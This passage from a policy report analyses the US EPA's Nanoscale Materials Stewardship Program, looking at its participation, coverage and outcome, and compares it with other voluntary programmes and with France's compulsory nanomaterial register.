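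Two commenters proposed letting participants who discovered they had missed a notice file it without penalty, and several suggested exempting participants from future nanomaterial reporting requirements. EPA refused, writing that it "will not exempt anyone from TSCA requirements for participating in the program". The law firm WilmerHale reported that EPA enforcement lawyers had attended the last public meeting on the programme's design, and that the agency had reportedly told a congressional subcommittee in December 2007 that companies were failing to file notices for nanomaterials. Hunton & Williams (2008), another law firm, told clients there were good reasons to work with EPA but warned them to make sure first that they complied with TSCA.

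Neither firm advised its clients to stay out. WilmerHale recommended that companies conduct an internal audit before submitting anything, because EPA had a separate policy of waiving penalties for violations that companies found, disclosed and corrected promptly. For a small company, an audit added legal fees to the four weeks of work for each material. WilmerHale also explained why companies might leave participation to others. If a good turnout persuaded EPA not to write rules, the whole industry would benefit, including companies that had avoided the costs and risks of participating.

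EPA had a reasonable case for refusing an amnesty. Companies that had filed their notices on time would have seen competitors excused for failing to do so, and anyone breaking the law could have used the programme to escape penalties. But EPA could have offered something narrower, such as a short period in which participants could file late notices without a fine. It chose to keep its enforcement powers intact and lost some participation as a result.

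Nobody surveyed the companies that stayed out, so how much legal risk deterred them is unknown. Makers of carbon nanotubes and fullerenes faced the greatest risk of having missed a notice, because EPA regarded these materials as likely to be new chemicals. EPA did not state explicitly in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that nanotubes were distinct from graphite and other listed forms of carbon until 31 October 2008, three months after the Basic Program's deadline. A nanotube maker deciding in July whether to take part could have been honestly unsure of its legal position. Makers of nanoscale titanium dioxide or silver had much less to fear, since the ordinary forms were on the inventory. Most commercial nanoscale forms of listed chemicals went unreported too, so legal risk can explain only part of the low turnout.

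### Who took part

In May 2008, almost four months after the launch, EPA had three submissions, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's notice *EPA Seeks Participants for In-Depth Portion of NMSP*. Ten more companies had promised data, and nobody had joined the In-Depth Program. Participation rose quickly around the July deadline and kept rising through the autumn. The last figures in the table below are the ones EPA officials gave GAO for its 2010 report.

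| Date | Submitters | Materials | In-Depth participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2008 (Basic Program deadline) | 16 | 91 | 1 |
| 1 September 2008 | 21 | 106 | not given |
| 23 October 2008 | 25 | more than 113 | 3 |
| 8 December 2008 | 29 | 123 | 4 |
| GAO's 2010 report | 31 | 132 | not given |

The deadline seems to have helped, since most of the first 16 submitters answered in the ten weeks before it. But almost as many arrived in the four months after it, and growth nearly stopped in the programme's second year. As of December 2008, seven organisations had promised data but not sent it. GAO's later total is too low for all of them to have done so.

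According to WilmerHale, EPA estimated that about 600 companies made or used nanoscale materials and expected 25 to 50% of them, or 150 to 300, to take part. The 240 responses in EPA's paperwork estimate fall within that range, so each response probably stood for one company. The 29 submitters in December 2008 were about 5% of the 600, and fewer than one in five of the companies EPA had contacted directly, even if every submitter was on its contact list.

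The number of materials reported, 123, looks better, but about half came from one participant. EPA's list of submissions includes more than 60 from Strem Chemicals, which supplies specialist chemicals to laboratories. These look like catalogue entries and include platinum, cobalt and gold particles in various coatings. The other 28 submitters sent about two materials each on average. They included BASF, Dow, DuPont and General Electric, as well as two trade associations, one for carbon black and one for synthetic silica.

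### What the submissions contained

Most submissions described the material's physical and chemical properties, its actual or planned uses, the basic manufacturing process and the company's precautions. EPA found that very few included studies of the material's toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. Many of the materials existed only for research and development. EPA thought information on these was useful because it showed which materials might reach the market next, but regulators can learn little from a laboratory sample about what the public is exposed to now.

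The submissions also varied greatly in length. EPA's web page *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* lists a 150-page file from the chemicals company Arkema and seven files from BASF, which range from 16 to 78 pages. The two shortest BASF files are the same length as EPA's blank form, which suggests they contain little beyond the answers on the form.

Some submitters left out even basic identifying information, such as the crystal structure of their material or the identity of its coating. EPA could not always determine the molecular identity of these materials and grouped them by what it knew of their core. It planned to ask the companies for clarification. Because crystal structure can affect toxicity, these omissions made the submissions less useful for judging hazard as well as for classification.

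### Calculating coverage

Like Defra, EPA had no official count of the materials in scope, but it built one from two public databases and compared it with the submissions it had received by 1 September 2008.

The first database, from the company Nanowerk, covered nanomaterials that suppliers offered for sale, and EPA drew 2,084 potential materials from it. EPA removed materials outside the programme's interests. It also removed those it regarded as new chemicals, such as nanotubes and fullerenes, because it wanted to compare only chemicals already on the inventory. This left 1,332 materials based on 199 existing chemicals. To separate commercial chemicals from laboratory samples, EPA looked for chemicals with at least five commercial forms in the database and found 54.

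EPA also used the Wilson Center's inventory of consumer products, which then listed 606 products. EPA staff could identify the nanomaterial, or make a reasonable guess, in 467 of them. These products contained 48 existing chemicals. EPA counted all 48 as commercially relevant, since it required only one product on sale.

Combining the two databases with the NMSP submissions, and counting each chemical once, gave 234 existing chemicals, of which 91 were commercially relevant.

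| What EPA counted | Identified | Reported to the NMSP | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All existing chemicals, commercial or research | 234 | 34 | 15% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported at any stage of development | 91 | 28 | 31% |
| Commercially relevant chemicals, reported as in commercial production | 91 | 15 | 16% |

EPA estimated that about 90% of the different nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported.

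The 15% figure is a poor guide to the market because it includes chemicals that may never have left the laboratory. The 31% figure treats a commercial chemical as covered if anyone reported any nanoscale form of it, even a research sample. For 13 of the 28 chemicals covered in this way, EPA received reports only on research samples. EPA could learn almost nothing about a factory making a metal oxide by the tonne from a report on a few grams of the same oxide in a laboratory catalogue. Leaving out those 13 chemicals gives 16%, which is a better measure of how much EPA learned about chemicals in commercial production.

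The 10% figure is lower because it counts materials rather than chemicals. EPA treated 10-nanometre and 20-nanometre particles of rutile, a crystal form of titanium dioxide, as two materials but one chemical. A report on either would cover the chemical and leave dozens of other sizes and coatings unreported. Since size and coating can affect toxicity, coverage of materials is the most relevant measure for judging hazard.

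EPA slightly understated the gap when it wrote that "nearly two-thirds" of the chemicals behind commercial nanomaterials had gone unreported, since 63 of 91 is 69%. Submissions that arrived after 1 September added six chemicals by December. Even if all six had been on the list of 91, coverage would have risen only to 37%.

All these percentages depend on databases that EPA acknowledged were uneven in quality. Nanowerk did not separate research from commercial materials, check suppliers' descriptions or regularly update what was available, and it omitted some types, including nanoclays and dendrimers. The Wilson Center relied on manufacturers' claims, so it could include products with no nanomaterial in them and was likely to miss products whose makers did not advertise any. EPA also kept foreign suppliers in the count because their materials might be imported, and both databases included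 products such as cosmetics and pesticides that TSCA does not cover. Including foreign suppliers and cosmetics makes the market look larger than the one EPA was asking about, while missing unadvertised uses makes it look smaller. The threshold of five commercial forms was EPA's judgement, and the agency asked for comments on it.

The overlap between the databases gives a rough idea of how much they both missed. Four of the 91 commercially relevant chemicals came only from NMSP submissions, so the two databases together held 87. Nanowerk had 54 and the Wilson Center 48, so they shared 54 + 48 − 87 = 15. Nanowerk thus had 15 of the Wilson Center's 48 chemicals. If it had the same share of all commercially relevant chemicals, the total would be about 54 × 48 ÷ 15, or roughly 170. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. It assumes that the two lists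 are independent samples of the same market, which is doubtful here because one covered raw materials and the other finished consumer goods. The result is too uncertain to replace EPA's 91, but the small overlap suggests that 91 was too low and that true coverage was below 31%.

EPA's comparison of existing chemicals also left out carbon nanotubes, the materials that most worried toxicologists. Nanowerk listed more than 400, and EPA counted each as a separate chemical because it had no policy on how to group them. The public list of NMSP submissions includes 13 nanotube materials from seven companies, about 3% of Nanowerk's total, although some confidential submissions may also have covered nanotubes.

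### Was the programme a success?

EPA published the interim report on 12 January 2009 and concluded that the programme "can be considered successful". The Environmental Defense Fund replied the next day with a press release, *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009). The two sides agreed on most of the facts, many of which the Fund had taken from EPA's report, but disagreed about what the programme should have achieved.

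EPA mainly argued that companies had provided considerable amounts of valuable data that it could not otherwise have obtained in less than a year. This is partly convincing, because neither database covered companies' precautions and the submissions on research materials helped EPA plan its own research. But EPA counted the year from the launch, which left out the time it had spent on planning. The Environmental Defense Fund counted from the committee's advice in 2005 and accused EPA of having "squandered precious time". The accusation is fair, because the committee had recommended preparing compulsory measures alongside the programme and EPA had not done so. But Denison went too far in writing that EPA had ignored the advice to limit the Basic Program to six months. EPA set a six-month target, then let the programme run past it.

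The Environmental Defense Fund said that submissions covered less than 10% of more than 1,000 commercial nanomaterials, and one-seventh of the chemical structures behind nanomaterials in use or development. The 10% claim holds up, because 123 materials is less than 10% of any total above 1,230, and Denison gave the total as 1,600 in his blog post before correcting it to more than 1,800. The one-seventh claim is also correct, but each side chose the figure that suited its case. One-seventh is the 15% figure, which includes research chemicals, while EPA's "nearly two-thirds" unreported was based on commercial chemicals, where coverage was about twice as high.

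The campaigners were right that the program had received hardly any safety data, and EPA said much the same. But this did not confirm, as the campaigners claimed, that few nanomaterials had been studied sufficiently. In the same press release, they complained that EPA could not tell whether participants had reported everything they knew. If so, a toxicity study missing from a submission, like an empty field on Defra's form, did not prove that no study existed. EPA had suggested that participants explain why information was unavailable, but had not required it. A compulsory question asking whether a company held any toxicity studies would have easily settled this for the participants.

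The Environmental Defense Fund also objected that companies had claimed much of the information as confidential. EPA confirmed that these claims limited what it could publish about individual submissions. Nine of the 29 submitters kept the identity of at least one material off the public list, and two of the nine also withheld their own names. But most of the chemical names were public, and EPA posted edited versions of confidential submissions when companies supplied them. Secrecy made it harder for outsiders to check EPA's conclusions, but it does not explain the lack of hazard data, because EPA could read the confidential files and found very few toxicity studies in them.

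EPA also gave a more concrete reason. The submissions had helped it identify several companies that needed to file notices under TSCA for their nanotubes and fullerenes, or to ask EPA formally whether they had to. It had found 18 materials that might be new chemicals, although some were still at the research stage and EPA stressed that its findings were not regulatory decisions. According to Technology Law Source's *Interim Report Lukewarm Response to EPA's Nanoscale Material Stewardship Program* (2009), that disclaimer should have relieved several companies. Identifying these companies was a real gain, since their notices would bring the materials under EPA's formal review, where it could restrict their use or require tests. It also showed that the lawyers had been right about the risk of taking part, and any company still undecided in January 2009 could see this in EPA's report.

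EPA also noted that participants had reported 12 of the 14 nanomaterials in a testing programme run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a forum of mostly wealthy countries. This is weak evidence of success, because the OECD had chosen the 14 for being on the market or close to it, and one submission was enough to count a material as covered. The figure shows that the NMSP had reached substances regulators already knew about.

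The committee's 2005 criteria support the critics. EPA qualified its favourable verdict by writing that it still needed a higher participation rate, more information from participants, a better understanding of whether their precautions were adequate and further lessons from the programme. It therefore had work to do on every criterion. EPA called the programme a success largely because it had been better than nothing, which was true but was a much lower standard than the committee had set.

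### Testing

EPA also considered it a success that four companies had joined the In-Depth Program: SouthWest NanoTechnologies, Swan Chemicals, Unidym and Selah Technologies. They offered carbon nanotubes and a carbon nanoparticle, sensible choices given the concern about nanotubes. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, expressed interest in a joint research programme. But EPA had assumed 15 responses in its estimates, and none of the large chemical companies that had sent existing data volunteered for new tests.

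Cost is the most likely reason that so few companies offered to sponsor tests. *EPA Needs to Manage Nanomaterial Risks More Effectively* (2011), by the EPA's Office of Inspector General, records four willing companies and mentions no test results. It also reports that a senior EPA research official later said traditional toxicity studies cost about $10 million per chemical and took five years. A company that paid for such studies would be helping competitors who made similar materials, and a bad result could ruin its own product.

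EPA concluded in the interim report that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". This is probably the report's best-supported finding. The companies in the Basic Program had already shown themselves more willing to cooperate than the rest of the industry, and only four of the 29 agreed to discuss testing. GAO later wrote that EPA had concluded that most companies would not voluntarily supply information. EPA's statement was about testing, although the turnout for the Basic Program would have supported GAO's version too.

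EPA said it would consider using TSCA to require reporting and testing. *Out of Hibernation* (Shudtz 2009), a commentary for the Center for Progressive Reform, a policy research group, welcomed the change but doubted that the law was strong enough. EPA could require companies to report only data that already existed, which was of little use if they had done no research. To require tests, EPA had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, and Shudtz asked how it could do that without hazard data.

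This resembles the circular problem Defra faced, but Shudtz slightly overstated it. As GAO explained, EPA could also require tests for chemicals produced in substantial quantities if they reached the environment in substantial quantities or if many people were exposed to them. This alternative helped little with nanomaterials, which companies often made in small amounts. If companies had no hazard data, compulsory reporting could reveal who made which materials and in what quantities, but not whether the materials were safe.

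### How the programme ended

EPA planned to run the NMSP until January 2010 but, according to its Office of Inspector General, ended it in December 2009 because of the limited response and began to develop mandatory reporting under TSCA. The Inspector General described industry participation as minimal but called the programme a positive step towards learning how to gather information on nanomaterials. The Inspector General judged that, two years after the programme closed, EPA still lacked the information to determine whether particular nanomaterials posed risks to health or the environment.

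EPA had promised a more detailed final report in early 2010 that would analyse how useful and complete the submissions were, improve the count of commercial materials, and evaluate the programme against its objectives. EPA appears never to have published it. GAO relied on the interim report when it assessed the programme in May 2010, and in December 2011 the Inspector General was still giving the December 2008 totals of 29 companies and 123 materials.

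## Other voluntary programmes and why some drew more participants

The low turnout in the UK and US could mean that companies will not volunteer safety information on any terms, or that Defra and EPA designed their schemes badly. Other voluntary programmes help decide between these explanations. Australia asked companies twice for nanomaterial information and got little. But in the 1990s EPA persuaded most of the largest US emitters of certain toxic chemicals to pledge cuts, and it later persuaded companies to supply hazard data on most chemicals sold in bulk. Medical journal editors got researchers to register clinical trials by refusing to publish unregistered ones.

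Rough participation rates exist for both nanomaterial schemes. Nanowerk's *Implementing successful voluntary nanotechnology environmental programs appears to be a challenge* (2007) reports a UK Department of Trade and Industry estimate that 372 UK organisations worked in micro- and nanomanufacturing. Defra's 13 submissions therefore came from at most 3.5% of them, although some of the 372 probably made nothing at the nanoscale. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology policy making* (2013) adds that industry sent 11 of the 13, so all four late submissions came from companies. It also reports that EPA had expected 240 Basic Program submissions from 180 companies. The 31 companies that took part were about 17% of that 180.

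### Shorter requests in Australia and Germany

Australia's chemicals regulator, the National Industrial Chemicals Notification and Assessment Scheme (NICNAS), asked for much less information than Defra or EPA did. In February 2006 it called on companies that had made or imported nanomaterials for industrial use during 2005 and 2006 to report the types, volumes and uses. According to GAO, it did not request toxicity data. The call excluded sunscreens, food additives and farm chemicals because they were outside its remit.

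Twenty-two companies reported 21 types of nanomaterial, 17 of them in commercial use. Metal oxides were the largest group. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology risk discussion is heating up in Australia* (2007) notes that Australia imported all the materials, mainly in products that already contained them, and that companies used more than half of them in amounts below one tonne a year. A one-tonne reporting threshold, like the one in the EU's chemicals law, would have missed those materials.

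NICNAS published the results in January 2007, and the Greens in New South Wales responded by calling for an immediate moratorium on new consumer products containing nanomaterials. Companies that had cooperated may have noticed that their answers had helped start a campaign against their products, though there is no direct evidence that this discouraged participation.

The second call, in October 2008, covered research as well as commercial use and applied to any nanomaterial above 100 grams a year. Only seven companies replied, and they reported six nanomaterials, according to Nanowerk's *Limited response to Australian nanomaterials information call* (2010). That was about 70% fewer nanomaterials than in 2006, even though the second call was broader. The drop almost certainly reflects who replied, not a decline in the number of nanomaterials in Australia. NICNAS had meant to use the 2006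 results as a baseline for measuring trends, but a voluntary call can't measure a trend unless roughly the same companies answer each time.

The 2008 call included one useful question, which asked companies what safety data they held without asking them to hand any over. Six of the seven said they had some data on physical and chemical properties and on toxicity to animals or people, and four said they had some on environmental effects. NICNAS concluded that the amount was minimal. Such a question removes much of the doubt left by the blank fields on Defra's form. However, seven self-selected companies are too few to support conclusions about the rest of the industry.

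The Australian results suggest that a long form was not the main problem. Australia's 2006 call drew more companies than Defra's scheme despite the country's smaller economy, and its shorter form may have helped. But the 2008 call also required little of companies and drew fewer.

A German survey drew more participants. The Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health and the chemical industry association sent an anonymous questionnaire to 656 companies, and a third replied (Nanowerk, 2008). The industry association's involvement and the anonymity probably reassured companies that worried about secrecy or enforcement, but anonymity also meant that nobody could ring a company to ask about a half-completed answer. The return rate overstates the survey's success, because only 21% of the 217 companies that replied worked with nanomaterials, so most respondents had nothing sensitive to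 disclose. Still, about 45 nanomaterial companies answered, more than Defra, EPA or NICNAS reached.

### The 33/50 Program

In 1991 EPA began asking companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The 33/50 Program was named for its targets, a 33% cut by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both measured against 1988 levels. It was EPA's first voluntary programme, and EPA wanted to test whether voluntary partnerships could reduce releases faster than regulation alone.

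US law already required factories to report their annual releases of more than 300 chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database. EPA therefore knew which companies released the 17 chemicals and how much. It wrote first to the chief executives of the "top 600" companies, those with the largest totals, and then to thousands of others. William Reilly, who headed EPA, argued that many companies were interested because cutting waste also saved them money. According to EPA, 236 of the first 600 had made clear commitments by the time of an early progress report.

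The programme's final report, EPA (1999), counted 1,294 participants among 10,167 eligible companies, or 13%. EPA had contacted 7,555 of the eligible companies, and about 17% of those joined. By this measure the programme did no better than the NMSP, which drew up to 19% of the 150 or more companies that EPA had approached directly. 33/50 differed in who joined. In the top group, 64% of the 509 companies took part, compared with 10% of the others. As a result, the 13% of companies that joined accounted for 62% of the 1988 total. EPA could not have concentrated on the largest producers of nanomaterials in the same way, because it had no list of them.

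Releases of the 17 chemicals, including waste sent elsewhere for treatment or disposal, fell from 1,496 million pounds (about 680,000 tonnes) in 1988 to 748 million in 1994, so the programme reached its final target a year early. Of the 779 companies for which EPA could compare pledges with outcomes, 593 met or exceeded their pledge.

It is much less clear how much of this the programme caused. In *Toxic Substances*, from 1994, GAO pointed out that 40% of the reductions had happened before the programme existed and that non-participants had made 26% of them. GAO also found it difficult to tell whether the reductions were valid and permanent. EPA's final figures allow a closer check:

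| Group | Companies | Releases in 1988 (million pounds) | Change, 1988–1990 | Change, 1990–1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,294 | 935 | −20% | −55% |
| Non-participants | 8,873 | 562 | −7% | −36% |

Participants were already cutting releases faster than other companies before EPA invited them to join. Converted to annual rates, their releases fell by 10.8% a year before 1990 and 14.6% a year afterwards, while non-participants' releases fell by 3.6% and then 8.5% a year. The gap between the two groups was about seven percentage points a year before the programme and about six during it. The programme seems to have attracted companies that were reducing releases anyway, and joining did not visibly widen their lead.

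There is better evidence that EPA's attention to the 17 chemicals mattered. Before the programme, releases of these chemicals fell by 15% and releases of other reported chemicals fell by 14%. Between 1990 and 1995, releases of the 17 fell by 47% and releases of the others by 25%. Part of the difference came from the Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting substances, including some on EPA's list. But releases of the rest of the 17 still fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 36%. The programme may have influenced companies that never joined it, or other regulations may have put more pressure on the 17 chemicals.

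The programme also had a measurement problem. EPA did not count waste that companies sent away for recycling or for burning as fuel, so a company could reduce its total by sending the same waste to a different destination.

The main lesson for nanomaterials is that 33/50 depended on a compulsory reporting law. Because factories had to publish their figures, EPA knew which companies to invite and could check what they did. Defra and EPA later asked nanomaterial companies to volunteer the same kind of basic information that the law had already provided for 33/50.

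### The High Production Volume Challenge

EPA's High Production Volume Challenge is a closer comparison because it asked companies for hazard data. EPA launched it in 1998 with industry associations and the Environmental Defense Fund, which later criticised the NMSP. The Challenge covered chemicals made in or imported into the US in amounts of at least a million pounds (about 450 tonnes) a year. EPA had found that most of these chemicals lacked a full set of basic safety tests.

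EPA published the list of chemicals and asked companies to sponsor them by name. A sponsor agreed to collect the existing studies, fill the gaps with new tests or reasoned estimates, and let EPA publish the results. EPA defined the data in advance, using a standard OECD set that included toxicity from short and repeated exposure, effects on reproduction and development, genetic damage, harm to aquatic life and the chemical's behaviour in the environment. Companies sponsored most of the chemicals on the list, often by forming groups that shared the cost.

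EPA also said it would use TSCA to order tests on chemicals that nobody sponsored. This threat was more credible for bulk chemicals than for nanomaterials, because EPA's power to order tests without evidence of danger depends partly on large production volumes, and producing a million pounds a year largely meets that condition.

Sharing costs was also easier for bulk chemicals. Companies that make the same solvent can split the cost of one study and all use the result. GAO reported that no maker or importer of carbon nanotubes had been able to show that its product was chemically identical to a competitor's, so EPA treated every company's nanotubes as a separate substance. Any tests a nanotube company paid for would therefore have officially described only its own product.

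The Challenge also had serious defects. Many data sets arrived late, and their quality varied. Sponsors could group similar chemicals and use results from one to estimate the hazards of another. This reduced animal testing and saved money, but it depended on the chemicals being similar enough. Some chemicals never found a sponsor. Companies had reason in 1998 to believe EPA's threat to order tests on such chemicals, but EPA did not issue its first rule doing so until 2006, and that rule covered only a small number of them.

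Even so, the NMSP's failure can't be explained simply by the agency or the law, because in the Challenge the same agency, working under the same law, got companies to volunteer hazard data and even to pay for new tests.

### Clinical trial registration

A clinical trial registry is a public list of medical studies in which researchers record what they plan to test, on whom and how they will judge the result. Its main purpose is to stop companies and researchers from hiding unfavourable trials, because people cannot ask for the results of a trial they do not know about.

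The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. A 1997 law required researchers to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions, but compliance was patchy, and registration of most other trials was voluntary. In 2004 New York State sued the drug company GlaxoSmithKline over unpublished trial data, and the company settled. That September the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, announced that its journals would consider a new trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule took effect in July 2005, and researchers with trials already under way had until September to register them. Registrations on ClinicalTrials.gov rose steeply that year.

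The editors had no legal power over researchers, but they controlled publication, which drug companies need to persuade doctors and academics need for their careers. Registration also took little effort, since it required only a short form and no new experiments. The journals did not need a list of all trials, because researchers who wanted to publish had to come to them.

The first registrations were often poor. Some companies described the drug vaguely or left the main outcome blank. A blank outcome defeats much of the purpose of registration, because researchers can then choose whichever outcome looks best afterwards. The editors responded by specifying the minimum that an entry had to contain, whereas Defra had told companies that they could leave any field empty. Registration also revealed only that a trial existed and how its researchers had planned it. A US law in 2007 later required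 the results of many trials as well.

The same approach would have solved only part of the nanomaterial problem. Journals could have required authors to register toxicity studies or report the length and crystal structure of the particles they tested, and university laboratories would probably have complied. But a paint manufacturer can sell paint without publishing in a journal. Its access to the market depends on customers, insurers and regulators, and none of them made participation in the VRS or the NMSP a condition of anything.

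### Conditions that past programmes had in common

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner analysed this question in *The challenges of adopting voluntary health, safety and environment measures* (2007), published while the UK scheme was still running. They studied a sample of the more than 200 voluntary environmental programmes in the US over the previous 20 years.

According to Nanowerk's summary of the findings, successful programmes offered clear incentives, such as lower costs, good publicity and technical help. Companies signed commitments and reported on them periodically. The information was of good quality, the programme's design, reporting and evaluation were open to outsiders, and there was a clear baseline for measuring progress. The government also threatened harsher measures, such as legislation, if the voluntary approach failed.

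Hansen told Nanowerk that Defra had involved outside groups in designing its scheme. Besides the 37 replies to its consultation, Defra (2009) recorded discussions at its stakeholder forum and 4,484 visits to the consultation web pages. But Hansen found no technical assistance, favourable publicity, signed commitments or quality checks. Defra did offer telephone advice and site visits the following year. The table applies the list to both nanomaterial schemes and, for comparison, to 33/50.

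| Condition | UK VRS | US NMSP | 33/50 Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance and technical help | Better guidance after 18 months, then phone advice and site visits | Letters, calls, meetings and conference talks | Follow-up by EPA staff, mostly with the largest companies |
| Public recognition | None | Online list of participants | Publicity for companies' commitments |
| Signed commitments and periodic reporting | None | None in the Basic Program; agreed test plans in the In-Depth Program | Company pledges, checked against compulsory yearly figures |
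| Checks on quality | None | None before submission | Standard reporting categories, though GAO doubted some reductions |
| Baseline or target | None | A deadline, but no required number of submissions | 1988 baseline, with targets for 1992 and 1995 |
| Public access to data | None without the owner's consent | Partial, because of confidentiality claims | Full, through the public inventory |
| Regulatory threat | Compulsion possible, with no date or trigger | A review date, but no trigger | New air emission standards on the way, and a treaty phase-out for some chemicals |

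The VRS met almost none of the conditions while most companies were deciding whether to take part. The NMSP met more of them and had a somewhat higher participation rate, which fits the analysis. But the difference is small, and the two rates are based on different and unreliable counts of companies in the industry.

Hansen and Tickner's list is limited as evidence because they looked for features that successful programmes shared. To show that a regulatory threat raises participation, they would also need to know how often unsuccessful programmes had made threats. Publicity, guidance and stakeholder meetings cost an agency little, so many failed programmes may have had them too.

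Bowman and Gilligan argued in *The Private Dimension in the Regulation of Nanotechnologies* (2010) that self-regulation also needs independent oversight and sanctions. The codes of conduct for nanotechnology had neither. In a survey published by Nanowerk, business school professor Claire Auplat found that the codes dealt more with management principles than with the technology's risks, and included no way to tell whether anyone had followed them. The website of one code, the UK's Responsible NanoCode, had disappeared by 2013.

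Dorbeck-Jung (2011), in *Soft regulation and responsible nanotechnological development in the European Union*, distinguished a company's ability to follow a rule from its willingness to do so. Ability depends on understanding the rule and having the money and staff to comply. Willingness depends on sanctions, rewards, social pressure and the company's own interests. The distinction is useful because guidance helps a small company that does not understand the form, but not a large one that understands it and would rather not answer. Defra's 2008 changes mostly addressed ability.

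### Which explanations the comparison supports

Being voluntary does not by itself explain why the nanomaterial schemes failed, since the High Production Volume Challenge was voluntary too. Weak outreach is not a sufficient explanation either, since EPA worked much harder than Defra to recruit companies and still reached about 5% of the industry. The legal risk that American lawyers warned about is also insufficient, because turnout was poor in the UK and Australia too, where nobody seems to have raised that risk prominently.

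The case for a list of targets is stronger. EPA had a list of companies for 33/50 and a list of chemicals for the Challenge, so it could see which companies or chemicals were missing. Defra, EPA and NICNAS all issued open calls for nanomaterials, so they could not tell which companies had stayed silent. The German survey, which also started from a list, did better than any of the three.

The comparison also suggests that participants need to gain something by taking part or lose something by staying out. Companies that ignored the VRS lost nothing. In 33/50, companies could lower their waste costs and improve their public record, which they had reason to want because their emissions were already public. In the Challenge, companies could avoid a test order, and in clinical trials they could get published.

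The importance of each feature is much harder to judge because they tend to occur together. The Challenge had a published list, a believable threat, standard data requirements and large companies that could share costs. Any one of these might have been enough, or all four might have been necessary. The effect of company size is especially hard to isolate. Large companies joined 33/50 at more than six times the rate of the others, but EPA also contacted them first and followed up with them most. People GAO interviewed pointed out that nanomaterials were often developed in small start-ups, so a better-designed scheme might still have received few answers from companies with ten employees.

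The programmes also asked for different things. A company that reports a cut in emissions gets good publicity, which it may not get from handing over a toxicity study. Only the Challenge asked for information that could damage a product. It covered chemicals that had been on sale for decades, and their makers had less to fear from a single bad result than a company with one new material.

Hansen and Tickner recommended that any voluntary nanomaterial scheme become compulsory after no more than three years. This would create a credible threat without an immediate law and give companies time to learn how to produce the data. A company that knew it would have to report in 2009 would have had a reason to start in 2006, when it could still influence the reporting form and get help with it. Neither Defra nor EPA announced such a date, so their schemes provide no evidence on whether it would have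 worked.

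## Compulsory reporting in France and the European Union

In June 2009 UK ministers were still deciding whether their next nanomaterial scheme should be voluntary. In July 2010 France passed a law requiring companies to declare every year which nanomaterials they handled. The EU considered and rejected a similar register for all its members, but later changed REACH, its chemicals law, to require companies to supply safety data on nanoscale forms.

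### The French declaration

The French duty to declare comes from a law of 12 July 2010, which added two articles to the Environment Code. A decree of February 2012 defined who had to declare, and an order of August 2012 set out the contents. Companies could file on the register's website, R-Nano, from 1 January 2013, just under two and a half years after the law. This was slightly less time than EPA had spent planning its voluntary programme, but it understates how long France took a little, because a law of August 2009 had already committed the state to compulsory declaration.

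The register's annual report, *Éléments issus des déclarations des substances à l’état nanoparticulaire* (2026), describes the rules. Manufacturers, importers and distributors must declare any nanomaterial they handle in quantities above 100 grams a year. They file one declaration for each substance, normally before 1 May, covering the previous calendar year. The duty applies to substances deliberately made at the nanoscale, with at least half of the particles, by number, between 1 and 100 nanometres. Like Defra, France left out particles fixed in a solid unless the product is meant to release them. Companies that sell only to consumers do not have to declare.

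The form covers the substance's identity, including particle size, surface area and coating, along with quantities, uses and professional customers. Distributors rarely know the particle size of what they sell, so suppliers can give customers the number of their own declaration. The customer enters that number, and the website copies the technical details into the new declaration but shows the customer only the chemical name. In 2025, 92% of declarations used this function. Foreign suppliers do not have to declare, but 103 foreign entities took part in 2025, mostly to help their French customers.

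A company that fails to declare risks an administrative fine of up to €3,000 and a further penalty of up to €300 a day. These sums are small for a chemical manufacturer but matter to a small distributor. Inspectors also check compliance on site. Inspection des installations classées (2025), a report by the state body that inspects industrial sites, records a follow-up check on the nanoparticle rules at Toyo Ink's plant in Oissel, near Rouen, a year after an earlier inspection.

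### Participation in France

| | 2013 (first year) | 2014 | 2025 (latest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French companies and other bodies declaring | 670 | 1,490 | 1,092 |
| Declarations, including foreign suppliers' | 3,409 | 10,417 | 9,799 |
| Tonnes produced in France or imported | 494,462 | 397,131 | 339,905 |

The UK scheme drew 13 submissions in two years. The French figures are far higher, but they count different things. Most French declarants are distributors, so one batch of material can produce several declarations as it passes from importer to wholesaler to retailer's supplier. A French company also declares each substance separately every year, whereas a UK participant could send everything it had in a single submission. Defra also asked for toxicity data, which the French form does not include. The fairest comparison is between the numbers of organisations, 670 in France and 13 in the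 UK, though the French total includes many wholesalers of a kind Defra made little effort to reach. If only one in ten of the 670 had made or imported nanomaterials, the French scheme would still have reached five times as many of these companies as the UK scheme did.

The number of French declarants more than doubled in the second year, so at least half of those required to declare had probably missed the first deadline. The early tonnages are also doubtful. Declared imports fell by 42% between 2013 and 2014, from about 212,000 tonnes to 122,000, even though the number of declarants rose. Mistakes in the first year's forms are a much more likely explanation than a real collapse in imports.

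The number of French declarants has fallen by 27% since 2014, although it has been steady for three years. Companies may have merged, stopped using nanomaterials or stopped declaring them, and the totals don't show which. R-Nano counts only companies that declare, so its data can't show what share of the companies required to declare do so.

### Content in France

In the first year, 41% of the 2,776 usable declarations did not identify the chemical, according to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, manages the register and reviewed the 52,000 reports it had received from 2013 to 2017. It found that 90% of the data on properties such as size and surface area were unusable and that only 10% of the reports gave correct information on use, according to *Nanomaterials*, its summary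 of the review.

ANSES put much of the blame on concessions that officials made at the start to help companies. The form allowed companies to write "information unavailable" in fields that the law required them to complete. Defra had made a similar concession when it told participants to fill in what they could. In January 2022 ANSES removed the "information unavailable" option for companies at the top of the supply chain, so importers can no longer cite their supplier as the reason for missing data.

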